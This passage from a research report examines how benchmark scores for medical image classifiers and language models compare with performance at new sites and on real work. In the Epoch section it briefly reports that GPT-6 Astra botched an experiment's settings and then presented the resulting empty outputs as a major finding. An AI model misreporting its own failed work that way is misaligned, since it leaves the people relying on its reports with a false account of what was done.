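The size of the drop is very uncertain. The data include only 50 tissue slides from the five hospitals, and scores at the new hospital varied across repeated training runs with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a network of the same kind scored 96.6% at its training hospitals, 78.7% at one new hospital and 67.3% at another. The score at the training hospitals may also be too high. *PRISM* (2026), which uses the same data, treats its own within-hospital results as an upper bound because patches from one slide can end up in both the training and test sets.

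Networks trained on large collections of tissue images still have this problem. *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity* (2026) tested whether models could tell which of two samples matched a reference image. On one of its two datasets, specialised pathology networks were right 63% to 69% of the time when all the samples came from one institution. When the matching sample came from a different institution, they were right only 18% to 44% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They must often have chosen the wrong sample because it came from the same institution as the reference. Multimodal language models were less affected by the change of institution.

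Koh and colleagues included only datasets with large drops in performance, so we can't tell from their table how common such drops are. One dataset they left out was for recognising objects from self-driving cars in new locations, where performance did not fall appreciably.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if the damage isn't caught early. Thailand has about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million people with diabetes. Google developed a system that grades photographs of the retina. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared such a system with human graders on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme, all of which were gradable.

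A clinic can't leave out ungradable photographs. Suppose a system refuses 20 of 100 patients' photographs and grades 76 of the other 80 correctly. Its accuracy is 95% on the photographs it grades, but only 76 of the 100 patients receive a correct grade. The other 24 may need a second photograph or a visit to a specialist. Refusing to grade a bad photograph is often right, and safer than guessing, but it still takes up patients' and staff members' time.

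For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched the system in use and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics. They found that social and physical conditions in the clinics affected the system's performance, the nurses' work and the patients' experience. Observation and interviews are good for discovering such problems, but they can't measure how accurately a system grades images.

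Before the system arrived, a nurse assessed each photograph and then sent it to an ophthalmologist. Beede and colleagues found that some nurses assessed the photographs better than others. A system could be less accurate in a clinic than in the laboratory and still improve on that arrangement.

In a later study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues measured accuracy in several Thai clinics, following 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. The system graded photographs on the spot, and its accuracy for sight-threatening disease was 94.7%. The clinics referred 31.5% of the patients, some of them for ungradable photographs or poor vision. Retinal specialists checked every photograph as a safety measure, so the study supports using the system under supervision but is weaker evidence for using it alone.

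### Mammography screening in a randomised trial

The best evidence of success comes from breast screening. Many screening programmes, including Germany's, require two radiologists to read every mammogram independently, although radiologists are in short supply, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to AI-supported reading. The AI gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and helped them find suspicious areas.

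*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) presents the final results, which concern interval cancers. These are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round.

| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
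| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial doesn't show that AI support reduces interval cancers. Its purpose was to check that AI support didn't raise the rate by 20% or more, and the upper limit of 18% narrowly meets that standard.

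The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant. Most of it comes from finding more cancers at screening. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, reports 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With AI support, it is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Extra detections raise this figure even if some of the cancers would never have caused harm. The position paper argues that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit. AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

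Because the trial assigned women at random, differences between the groups of patients can't explain these results. But it compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, so it doesn't show how accurate the AI would be alone. It also took place within one country's screening programme, so it didn't test the system in a very different one.

Evidence from Norway gives some reason for optimism about such moves. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* lists AUCs of 0.921 to 0.928 for three commercial systems on Norwegian screening mammograms, and 0.925 for a system trained on that data. If the commercial systems performed much worse in Norway than elsewhere, the locally trained system should have scored higher than they did. The commercial systems may have been trained on similar mammograms, though, and the figures come from different studies.

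European practice recommendations published as *ESR Essentials* cite a review in which AI outperformed radiologists on ordinary mammograms in laboratory studies, with an AUC of 0.87 to their 0.81. When AI was compared with radiologists' original decisions on consecutive women in real screening, it was only about as good as they were. Radiologists may read less carefully, or with less information, in an experiment than at work, in which case the experiment gives a human baseline that is too low.

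*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in medicine, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have tested AI in randomised trials.

### Do better ImageNet models help after retraining?

In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested whether choosing a model with a higher ImageNet score helps with practical tasks. They retrained 19 models, with ImageNet accuracies of 57% to 83%, on each of six datasets, carefully tuning the training settings for each model. For models above 70% on ImageNet, the table shows how much the score on each task, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose for every 10 points of ImageNet accuracy.

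| Task | Gain per 10 ImageNet points |
|---|---|
| Proteins in microscope images | 2.9 |
| Animals in camera-trap pictures | 1.1 |
| Melanoma in skin photographs | 0.5 |
| Diseases of cassava leaves | 0.2 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.1 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.0 |

Including the weaker models gives a clear upward trend, so early progress on ImageNet helped. Later progress helped little on four of the six tasks. The individual slopes are uncertain because they are based on fewer than 19 models and the correlations are no higher than 0.44.

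Most models were already more than 99% accurate on the satellite images, so there was little left to gain. There was more room for improvement on eye disease. The winners of a public competition on the same data scored 0.936, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with clinicians. Even after adding training data and using larger images, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt got 0.896 from a ResNet-50 and 0.890 from a ResNet-152, which is larger and more accurate on ImageNet. More varied changes to the colour and geometry of the training images alone raised the score by about 0.03.

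An earlier study found that ImageNet accuracy predicted results well on 12 other datasets, all taken from the web. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt reproduced this finding for CIFAR-10, so their methods probably don't explain why their other results differ. They suspect that ImageNet progress carries over better to other web pictures than to images from microscopes and clinics. Models trained on more varied data did somewhat better, and one large CLIP model beat all the earlier models on four of the six tasks.

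These results are compatible with the straight-line relationships that Miller and colleagues found between standard and shifted accuracy. Miller's team tested classifiers on new images of the same classes without retraining them, whereas each model here learned new classes from thousands of local examples. Such training can make up for a weaker starting point, but it doesn't protect against later shifts. The camera-trap test, for example, used only camera locations from the training set, so it didn't measure accuracy at new ones.

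### How far the known cases can be generalised

Published studies may overrepresent failures, because researchers have more reason to investigate a system when they suspect a problem. DeGrave and colleagues, for example, chose COVID-19 detectors whose training data seemed very likely to produce shortcuts. Other failures may go unreported, because a company has little reason to publicise that a hospital has stopped using its product. Without a representative sample of systems in use, nobody can say how large the average gap is between performance in the laboratory and in the workplace.

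Testing a network at one external site doesn't show how well it will perform at others. Zech and colleagues cite a study of networks for eye disease that found AUCs from 0.889 to 0.983 at different external hospital systems. A researcher who tested at only one of these systems could have found a serious failure or almost none, depending on the system.

Most laboratory tests also use the classifier unaltered, whereas an organisation can retrain it on its own images, adjust the score at which it raises an alarm, or have a person check its answers. A large drop in accuracy in these tests therefore tends to exaggerate the problem for organisations that take these steps. The drop may be realistic for those that install a system without checking it locally.

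The product can also change. On the Norwegian screening data, version 1.7 of one mammography system gave its highest risk score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. The newer version did no better on interval cancers, which the radiologists had missed (45.0% with version 1.7 and 44.5% with version 2.1). MASAI used version 1.7, so a hospital that buys the newer version can't assume it will get exactly the trial's results.

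## Language model benchmarks rebuilt with new questions and corrected answers

Developers quote benchmark scores when they release language models, the programs behind chatbots. Most of these benchmarks are public sets of questions with recorded answers. Researchers have checked them in the same ways as ImageNet, by writing new questions, correcting the recorded answers and altering details. Every image classifier lost accuracy on new photographs, but some language models lose none on new questions, while others lose enough to fall well down the ranking.

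### New school mathematics problems

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues tested models on 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k. They modelled the project on Recht and colleagues' re-creation of the ImageNet test set.

The writers of the new problems used no language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote others that needed the same number of steps. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing its answer, and the team dropped any problem for which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team discarded another 170 to keep the answers about as large as GSM8K's, since models do worse with large numbers.

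To check that the new problems resembled the old ones, the team asked 19 people to pick out the one new problem in a group of five. They were right 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Another 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.4 new ones and 4.1 old ones. The new problems don't seem to have been harder, though 14 people are too few to rule out a modest difference in difficulty.

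Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse, while GPT, Claude and Gemini models did about as well on both sets. These differences appeared even among models with similar GSM8K scores, so a difference in difficulty between the two sets can't easily explain them. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the GSM8K test tended to lose more accuracy (a rank correlation of about 0.6), which suggests that some had partly memorised it.

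Memorisation had inflated these models' scores, but they could still solve new problems. Phi-2's score fell by 6%, yet it still solved more than half of GSM1k. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company kept the test out of the training data for that model alone. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the test.

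### New versions of competition problems

By late 2025 GSM8K had become too easy to distinguish between the best models. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automatically generated new versions of harder problems. For each problem, a language model writes a template and two programs, one that picks new values and one that calculates the answer. For example, "Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob" becomes a problem in which any person has $n$ apples and gives $k$ to another, with the answer $n-k$. The answer program must reproduce the original answer when given the original numbers.

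The team tested 16 models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, five times on each problem. AIME is an American school competition with 30 problems a year. Beyond-AIME is at least as hard but much less widely used.

| Test | Original problems | New versions | Change in points | Models that lost accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.9% | 95.2% | +0.4 | 1 of 16 |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.3% | 57.3% | −1.0 | 10 of 16 |
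| AIME 2025 | 79.2% | 72.1% | −7.1 | 16 of 16 |
| AIME 2024 | 84.5% | 70.3% | −14.2 | 16 of 16 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models were familiar with particular AIME problems. In one failure, a model reused a list that covered every case in the original problem but not in the new version.

New numbers could also make a problem harder for anyone, because the people who set competitions often choose values that work out neatly. Two results count against this explanation. Scores on Beyond-AIME changed little, although its new versions came from the same process. Scores also fell about twice as far on AIME 2024, which had been in circulation longer, as on the other AIME year, although the team had altered both by similar amounts. The drop on AIME 2024 was again about twice as large when either of two other language models wrote the new versions.

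However, each year has only 30 problems, and the team's confidence intervals account for differences between models but not for the choice of problems. Cheng and colleagues suggest repeating the test with problems published after all the models had finished training, which should show no drop. Comparing human accuracy on the old and new versions would be another good check. The study doesn't do this, though experts solved the new versions to confirm the answers.

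Model rankings on the old and new versions of AIME 2024 were fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But GLM-4.6 fell from a tie for fourth place to twelfth, and MiniMax M2 lost 29 points. When Recht and colleagues tested 67 networks on ImageNetV2, none moved more than five places in the ranking.

### Irrelevant details and altered coding tasks

*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Mirzadeh and colleagues as evidence that models with high scores on word problems often fail when someone renames the people, changes the numbers or adds a clause that doesn't affect the answer. Cheng and colleagues changed names, numbers and wording in their new versions of GSM8K, and 15 of the 16 models did slightly better on them, so renaming and renumbering no longer seem to matter much at this level. They didn't add irrelevant clauses, so their result doesn't show whether these models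 would ignore them.

Rewording has a modest effect on other tests too. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that paraphrasing the questions changed models' accuracy but largely preserved their rankings.

Changing what a task requires has a larger effect. According to the research group Epoch AI, DeepSWE consists of 113 programming tasks that its makers wrote from scratch to limit leaks. A second test, MaxxBench, changes the requirements or starting code in 89 of them, for example by asking for lowercase filenames. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reran the comparison, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%.

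These drops could mean that the models were overfitted to the original tasks, which is the paper's interpretation. But an extra requirement can also make a task harder, and this comparison has no equivalent of Beyond-AIME to measure that effect.

### Questions from before and after a training cutoff

A model's training data end at a cutoff date, so they can't include questions written after it. Comparing the model's accuracy on questions from before and after the cutoff is therefore an easy way to look for memorised answers.

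The results depend on what the questions ask. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) tested models on forecasting questions, such as whether an event would happen by a given date. Models were more accurate on questions settled before their training cutoff than on later ones, by 5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 Mini and 26 for Claude Sonnet. A model can answer the earlier questions by recalling the news. The lead of models run on companies' servers over models run locally shrank from 35.8% on the earlier questions to 8.9% on the later ones, so much of that lead may have come from recall.

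*ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, found that 14 of 15 models did at least as well on questions whose source material was newer than their training cutoff as on older ones. Professional knowledge changes slowly, so a new document may contain little that older ones didn't. The newest models are also hard to test this way because the test has few questions from after their cutoffs, with only three for GPT-5.4.

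### Test questions in the training data

ImageNet's organisers chose the training images, so researchers can search them for copies of test images. Language models train on text from much of the web, and companies rarely publish their full training data. *Benchmark Contamination* distinguishes direct leaks, where the training data contains the questions and answers, from derivative leaks, where it contains only the material the questions came from. A medical exam can leak in the second way even if nobody posts it, because its answers come from published research.

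*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* looked for direct leaks of test questions in four base models, which are trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test question as leaked only if the model wrote it in full with the recorded answer. One model reproduced four programming problems in order, including a misspelling of "example".

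The table shows leaks from HumanEval (programming) and GSM8K, two of the 20 tests, along with average scores over all 20. Scores in the last column count every leaked question as wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval leaked | GSM8K leaked | Average score | Average, leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
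| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

Baidu's ERNIE drops from first place to last. The copied questions are very strong evidence that ERNIE's training data included the tests, but the lower average is a poor estimate of its ability. It assumes that ERNIE could not have solved any leaked question without having seen it. On GSM8K, the stricter marking cuts ERNIE's score from 91.2% to 17.2%, and no model with 80.1% of the questions leaked could have scored above 19.9%. Its accuracy on the remaining questions was

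$$\frac{17.2}{100-80.1}\approx 86\%$$

compared with about 92% on the leaked ones. By this measure the leak was worth only a few points. That could be an underestimate, because ERNIE may have trained on the remaining questions too without being able to recite them. The new versions that Cheng and colleagues made would give a better answer, but ERNIE was not among their 16 models.

Some finished models also seem to know parts of a test that they were never shown. In the same paper, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated what appeared to be hidden marking rules in 9 of 63 computer tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. In one task, it listed the vocal ranges that the marking program would check in a piece of choral music, though the instructions gave none. Harmony textbooks include standard vocal ranges, so this example is weaker evidence that the model knew the test than a copied misspelling. The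 counts also rely on an automatic judge.

Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, showed how far leaked test answers can distort a score. They trained tiny models on the public answers to nine of the ten tests in the HELM Lite collection. A model with 69 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, beat the best published score on all nine, including 98.0% on GSM8K. It scored 0% on the tenth, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 97.2%. Nobody could have told from the other nine scores that the model was useless. This was a worst case, and nothing suggests that ordinary developers go so far.

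### Correcting the recorded answers

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned parts of 15 older tests to make what they call "platinum" benchmarks. They ran several leading models and inspected every question that at least one of them got wrong. They corrected wrong recorded answers and removed ambiguous or contradictory questions, such as a GSM8K problem that mentions ten cattle stalls and then twenty.

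The last column shows how much of the models' average number of errors disappeared after the cleaning.

| Test | Questions checked | Removed | Answer corrected | Share of model errors due to bad questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple arithmetic stories) | 300 | 27 | 3 | 77% |
| GSM8K | 300 | 26 | 1 | 48% |
| MMLU high school mathematics | 270 | 2 | 0 | 5% |
| TabFact (reading tables) | 200 | 27 | 3 | 75% |
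| DROP (reading comprehension) | 250 | 41 | 6 | 77% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 0 | 10% |

The average error rate fell from 6.3% to 1.6% on SVAMP and from 3.4% to 1.9% on GSM8K. As with ImageNet, many apparent mistakes were due to errors in the answer key, but the proportion varied widely between tests.

Vendrow and colleagues found 27 flawed questions in GSM8K, but cleaning the benchmark removed only about five errors per model, so the models must have given the recorded answer to roughly four in five of the flawed questions. Many of these questions were probably ambiguous, and the recorded answer fit the most likely reading. Some models may also have memorised the answers, much as image classifiers learned to repeat ImageNet's wrong labels. Vendrow and colleagues didn't test this, and their method would miss any flawed question that every model answered as recorded.

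Models still failed some easy questions after the answer keys were corrected. Asked what was "full of ink" after someone stirred coffee with a pen, most models chose the pen instead of the coffee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet divided 4,422 students by 6 seats per bus, got exactly 737, and rounded up to 738 buses. These models date from January 2025 or earlier, so the examples show errors that noisy answer keys had hidden at the time, but they are weak evidence about newer models.

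Corrected answer keys need checking too. Fourteen experts re-examined part of MMLU, a widely used exam covering many subjects, to produce MMLU-Redux. It shares 100 mathematics questions with the platinum set, and the two differ on one. According to Vendrow and colleagues, an expert had accidentally replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

A cleaned test can also go out of date quickly. SWE-bench tests whether models can fix faults in real software. To make SWE-bench Verified, 93 professional developers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept 500, according to *RealSWE* (2026). OpenAI published this version in August 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026, citing flawed tests and leaks into training data (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) responds that every ranking should include the results of audits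 and leak checks, and a second score on any cleaner subset.

### Does reusing a test do more harm now?

ImageNet's rankings stayed largely intact despite years of reuse. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* accepts that evidence but argues that it no longer settles whether a reused test can be trusted, because leaks are now a bigger danger than overfitting. It recommends treating a test as leaked once anyone has put it online or sent it to a company's model.

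Under this rule, other researchers can't repeat a result exactly, because nobody can safely use a test twice. The paper accepts this drawback and proposes competitions in which many models face new questions at the same time. In the Konwinski Prize, for example, the organisers freeze the entries for three months and then test them on software faults that people reported during that time. Its authors worked at Kaggle, which hosts such competitions, so they have an interest in the proposal. Companies may also be unwilling to hand over their best models for testing on someone else's computers.

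Others dispute whether reusing a benchmark is harmless even when its questions stay secret. Reuse may have done ImageNet little harm because researchers mostly responded to new records on a single score. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) examines benchmarks that report several scores. On these, a model with a poor average can still be the best at coding or translation, so many more submissions give developers useful feedback.

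They worked out how many test questions, $n$, would guarantee accurate best scores after $k$ submissions, however cleverly developers used the feedback and whatever weights people gave the different scores. For a fixed level of accuracy,

$$n\ \text{grows like}\ \begin{cases}\log k & \text{if the number of scores is fixed}\\[2pt] \sqrt{k} & \text{if the number of scores is at least a constant times}\ \log k\end{cases}$$

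If the number of submissions $k$ rises from 100 to 10,000, $\log k$ doubles while $\sqrt{k}$ grows tenfold. Reaching the second case takes few scores because the number needed grows only with $\log k$.

Allouah and Duchi also simulated an attack on four collections of language model tests. They submitted thousands of random rules that assigned each question to one of two real models. A final system then took a majority vote among the rules that had done well. In one version, the attacker saw a rule's score only when it beat the best average so far. In the other, the attacker saw a rule's score on every task unless an earlier rule had done at least as well on all of them and better on at least one.

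When the attacker saw task-by-task scores, the final system came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials, compared with 49% when the attacker saw only record averages. It never came first on the held-out questions. The attack shows that detailed feedback can be exploited, but ordinary developers don't submit thousands of random rules. Allouah and Duchi don't establish how often the problem arises in normal work.

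### Ranking models and measuring an ability

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt a framework from psychological testing to separate the claims that people base on a score. Let $M(F)$ be the measured scores of a set of models $F$, $A$ a set of assumptions and $I$ the conclusion. The argument then has the form

$$M(F)\wedge A\rightarrow I$$

and a bolder conclusion needs more assumptions. The table applies four of their steps to a model that does well on AIME problems.

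| Step | Claim about the model | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | It would do as well on more problems of this kind | The problems are independent of the model, randomly drawn and numerous |
| Extrapolation | It would do as well on other mathematics tests | Results hold across related tests and ways of marking |
| Conceptualisation | It is good at mathematics | The problems and the marking capture what mathematics involves |
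| Decision | A school should use it to mark homework | The choice serves its purpose, is fair and has no harmful side effects |

Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that the ImageNet evidence supports claims about which classifier is better, but not about how accurate a classifier will be on other data. They cite ImageNot, a dataset built to differ from ImageNet. Six learning methods that had improved results on ImageNet produced similar improvements when researchers trained networks on ImageNot.

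Benchmark rankings are harder to defend for language models than for image classifiers. A flawed test can still rank models correctly if the flaw affects them all in much the same way, as ImageNetV2's harder photographs mostly did, but leaked questions help some models far more than others. A large lead that holds up on new questions is still good evidence that a model is better, and the correlations of 0.8 or more on AIME suggest that most of the ranking is sound. A lead of a few points on an old public test, however, could come entirely from test questions in one company's training data.

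It is also harder to say what a language model's score should generalise to. Most ImageNet classifiers were trained on the same known photographs, but language models are trained on different and often secret data, so a test that is new to one model may closely match what another was trained on.

ImageNet classifiers all did one task, but language models are tested on mathematics, law, coding and much else, so their ranking depends on how much weight each test gets. Someone who needs translations and someone who needs code may rightly prefer different models, and a single average could mislead both.

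Claims about general abilities such as "reasoning" need still more support. Freiesleben and Zezulka say such claims require a theory of what the ability is, how it relates to other abilities and which questions would reveal it. Psychologists have found such theories hard to establish even for people. The AIME results show why one would be useful. The 16 models solved 70% of the new versions, which most people could not do, but all 16 did worse than on the originals. Another test score won't settle whether this is strong reasoning with some help from memory or something less general, because the answer depends on what one means by reasoning.

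## Language model scores compared with performance on real work

A language model can score close to 100% on a very hard examination and still produce work that a client would refuse to pay for. The table gives 2026 scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports the first three, the first two of them in *GPT-6 Astra*. The fifth is from Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 professional tasks whose results a marker can verify.

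| Test | What the model has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Solve unfamiliar interactive puzzles | 99.9% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 98% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate ordinary computer programs | 72.6% |
| Epoch AI's work tasks | Do the work of one research organisation | 65% of the marking criteria |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete professional workflows | 42.6% |
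| Remote Labor Index | Complete freelance projects | about 21% |

Subtracting one of these percentages from another makes little sense, because a mathematics problem counts as solved if the final answer is right, while a freelance project counts only if a client would accept all of it. But someone who saw only the top two rows would probably have greatly overestimated the bottom two.

### The Remote Labor Index

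*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents, which are models that can operate a computer and work through many steps unaided, on 240 projects. The researchers bought most of the projects from freelancers on the job site Upwork. The projects include architectural plans, animated advertisements, product designs and data analysis. Each comes with the client's instructions, the input files and the professional's finished version. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project, and the full set cost about $144,000.

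Three people compare the agent's files with the professional's. They decide by majority whether the agent followed the instructions at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept the result. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best of six agents, Manus, passed six of the projects, or 2.5%. These were cheaper than average, worth $1,720 in total, or 1.2% of the set's total value. Across all the agents, the successes were mostly in audio editing, logos and advertisements, report writing and interactive charts. The judges found poor quality in 46% of the agents' work and missing parts in 36%. Some videos were only eight seconds long, though the client had asked for eight minutes.

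Mazeika and colleagues report that the judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliable judging than it seems, because nearly every project failed. Two judges who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. The team rechecked all the work that the judges had passed, which guards against false successes but not false failures.

There is also no ordinary human baseline. People score 100% by definition because the professional's work is the standard. A second freelancer with the same instructions would presumably fall short of that work fairly often, and a fair comparison would need to measure how often.

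### From 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months

The record rose slowly at first and then very fast. The table combines figures from the public ranking, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, with the 41.3% in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The last column converts each rate into a number of projects out of 240.

| Agent | Reported | Automation rate | Projects |
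|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | first half of 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

Sampling error can't explain a rise this large. If the 240 projects were a random sample of similar work, the margin of error on Fable 5.2's 41.3% would be about six points either way. Fable 5.2 also had a clear lead over its closest rivals, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which both scored about 21% according to Anthropic. Fable 5.2 still failed on 141 of the 240 projects.

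The agents' working conditions changed as the models improved. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that by July agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, a powerful graphics processor when they needed one, and $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because its output cost more. A second agent also inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The ranking lists no older model under these conditions, so readers can't tell from it how much of the rise came from the new conditions.

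The scoring rule also makes the score move quickly. Suppose that a project has 20 requirements, that an agent meets each one independently with probability $q$, and that the client rejects the work if any is missing. Then

$$\text{automation rate}=q^{20}$$

An agent that meets 83% of the requirements passes about 2.4% of projects. At 91% it passes about 15%, and at 96% about 44%. Real flaws aren't independent and projects vary in length, so these numbers only illustrate the effect. But they suggest that the agents of 2025 were closer to usable work than the 2.5% figure implied, and that the later jump reflects a steadier improvement in the share of requirements met. Mazeika and colleagues found some direct evidence of this. When judges compared agents' work side by side, newer models generally did better than older ones, even though almost none of the work was good enough to pass.

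### An automatic judge that overrated new models

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge to open the files and assess whether a client would accept them. The team adjusted the judge's strictness until it matched human verdicts on four earlier agents, whose average pass rate was 3.3%. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% under human judging, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%.

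Distribution shift affected the AI judge. Its strictness suited older agents' work but not the better-looking work of newer agents. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator and a crude 3D model that did not match it. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice the problem. Still, as with ImageNetV2, the agents' ranking was more reliable than their absolute scores. The AI judge ranked them in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

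### Work from one research organisation

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye marked the results against the criteria they would apply to an employee (2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average.

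The researchers regard 65% as a failure, because a manager would have rejected or returned all of those tasks. The models may also have met the easier criteria. In a small experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a major finding about the models. Fable 5.1 was shown many examples of Epoch's style but designed a graph too crowded to read easily, while a human designer produced a simple one.

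In a November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two in the title. Those two have the highest scores on Epoch's index of many benchmarks, but none of the six met the standard for an employee.

Two features of this test make the models look worse than they would in a typical week of work at Epoch. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. That leaves the tasks that are hard for models. The pass mark is also set for output that nobody corrects. A draft that meets 65% of the criteria may save an employee hours, or it may take up more time than it saves if its mistakes are hard to find.

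### Software that passes its tests

Programming allows a more direct comparison, because automatic tests and people can assess the same code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made this comparison in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a software project, reviewed 296 changes that AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 had written for three projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests, for reasons that included poor code quality and damage to other parts of the program.

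METR also showed the maintainers human-written changes that the projects had already adopted, and they accepted only 68% of those. The estimate of one half allows for this strictness, so it does not count against the agents the rejections that human programmers would also receive. METR adds that the agents could not revise their work after criticism, whereas human contributors normally can.

A model's benchmark scores don't establish whether it helps programmers. In METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. The developers, who mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved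 them 20%.

That result is out of date. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports a repeat of the experiment with later tools. Developers from the first study took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and these included some of the cases where AI helps most. A randomised trial can only measure the benefit on tasks that people are willing to do with or without AI.

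### What a model knows and what its user can do

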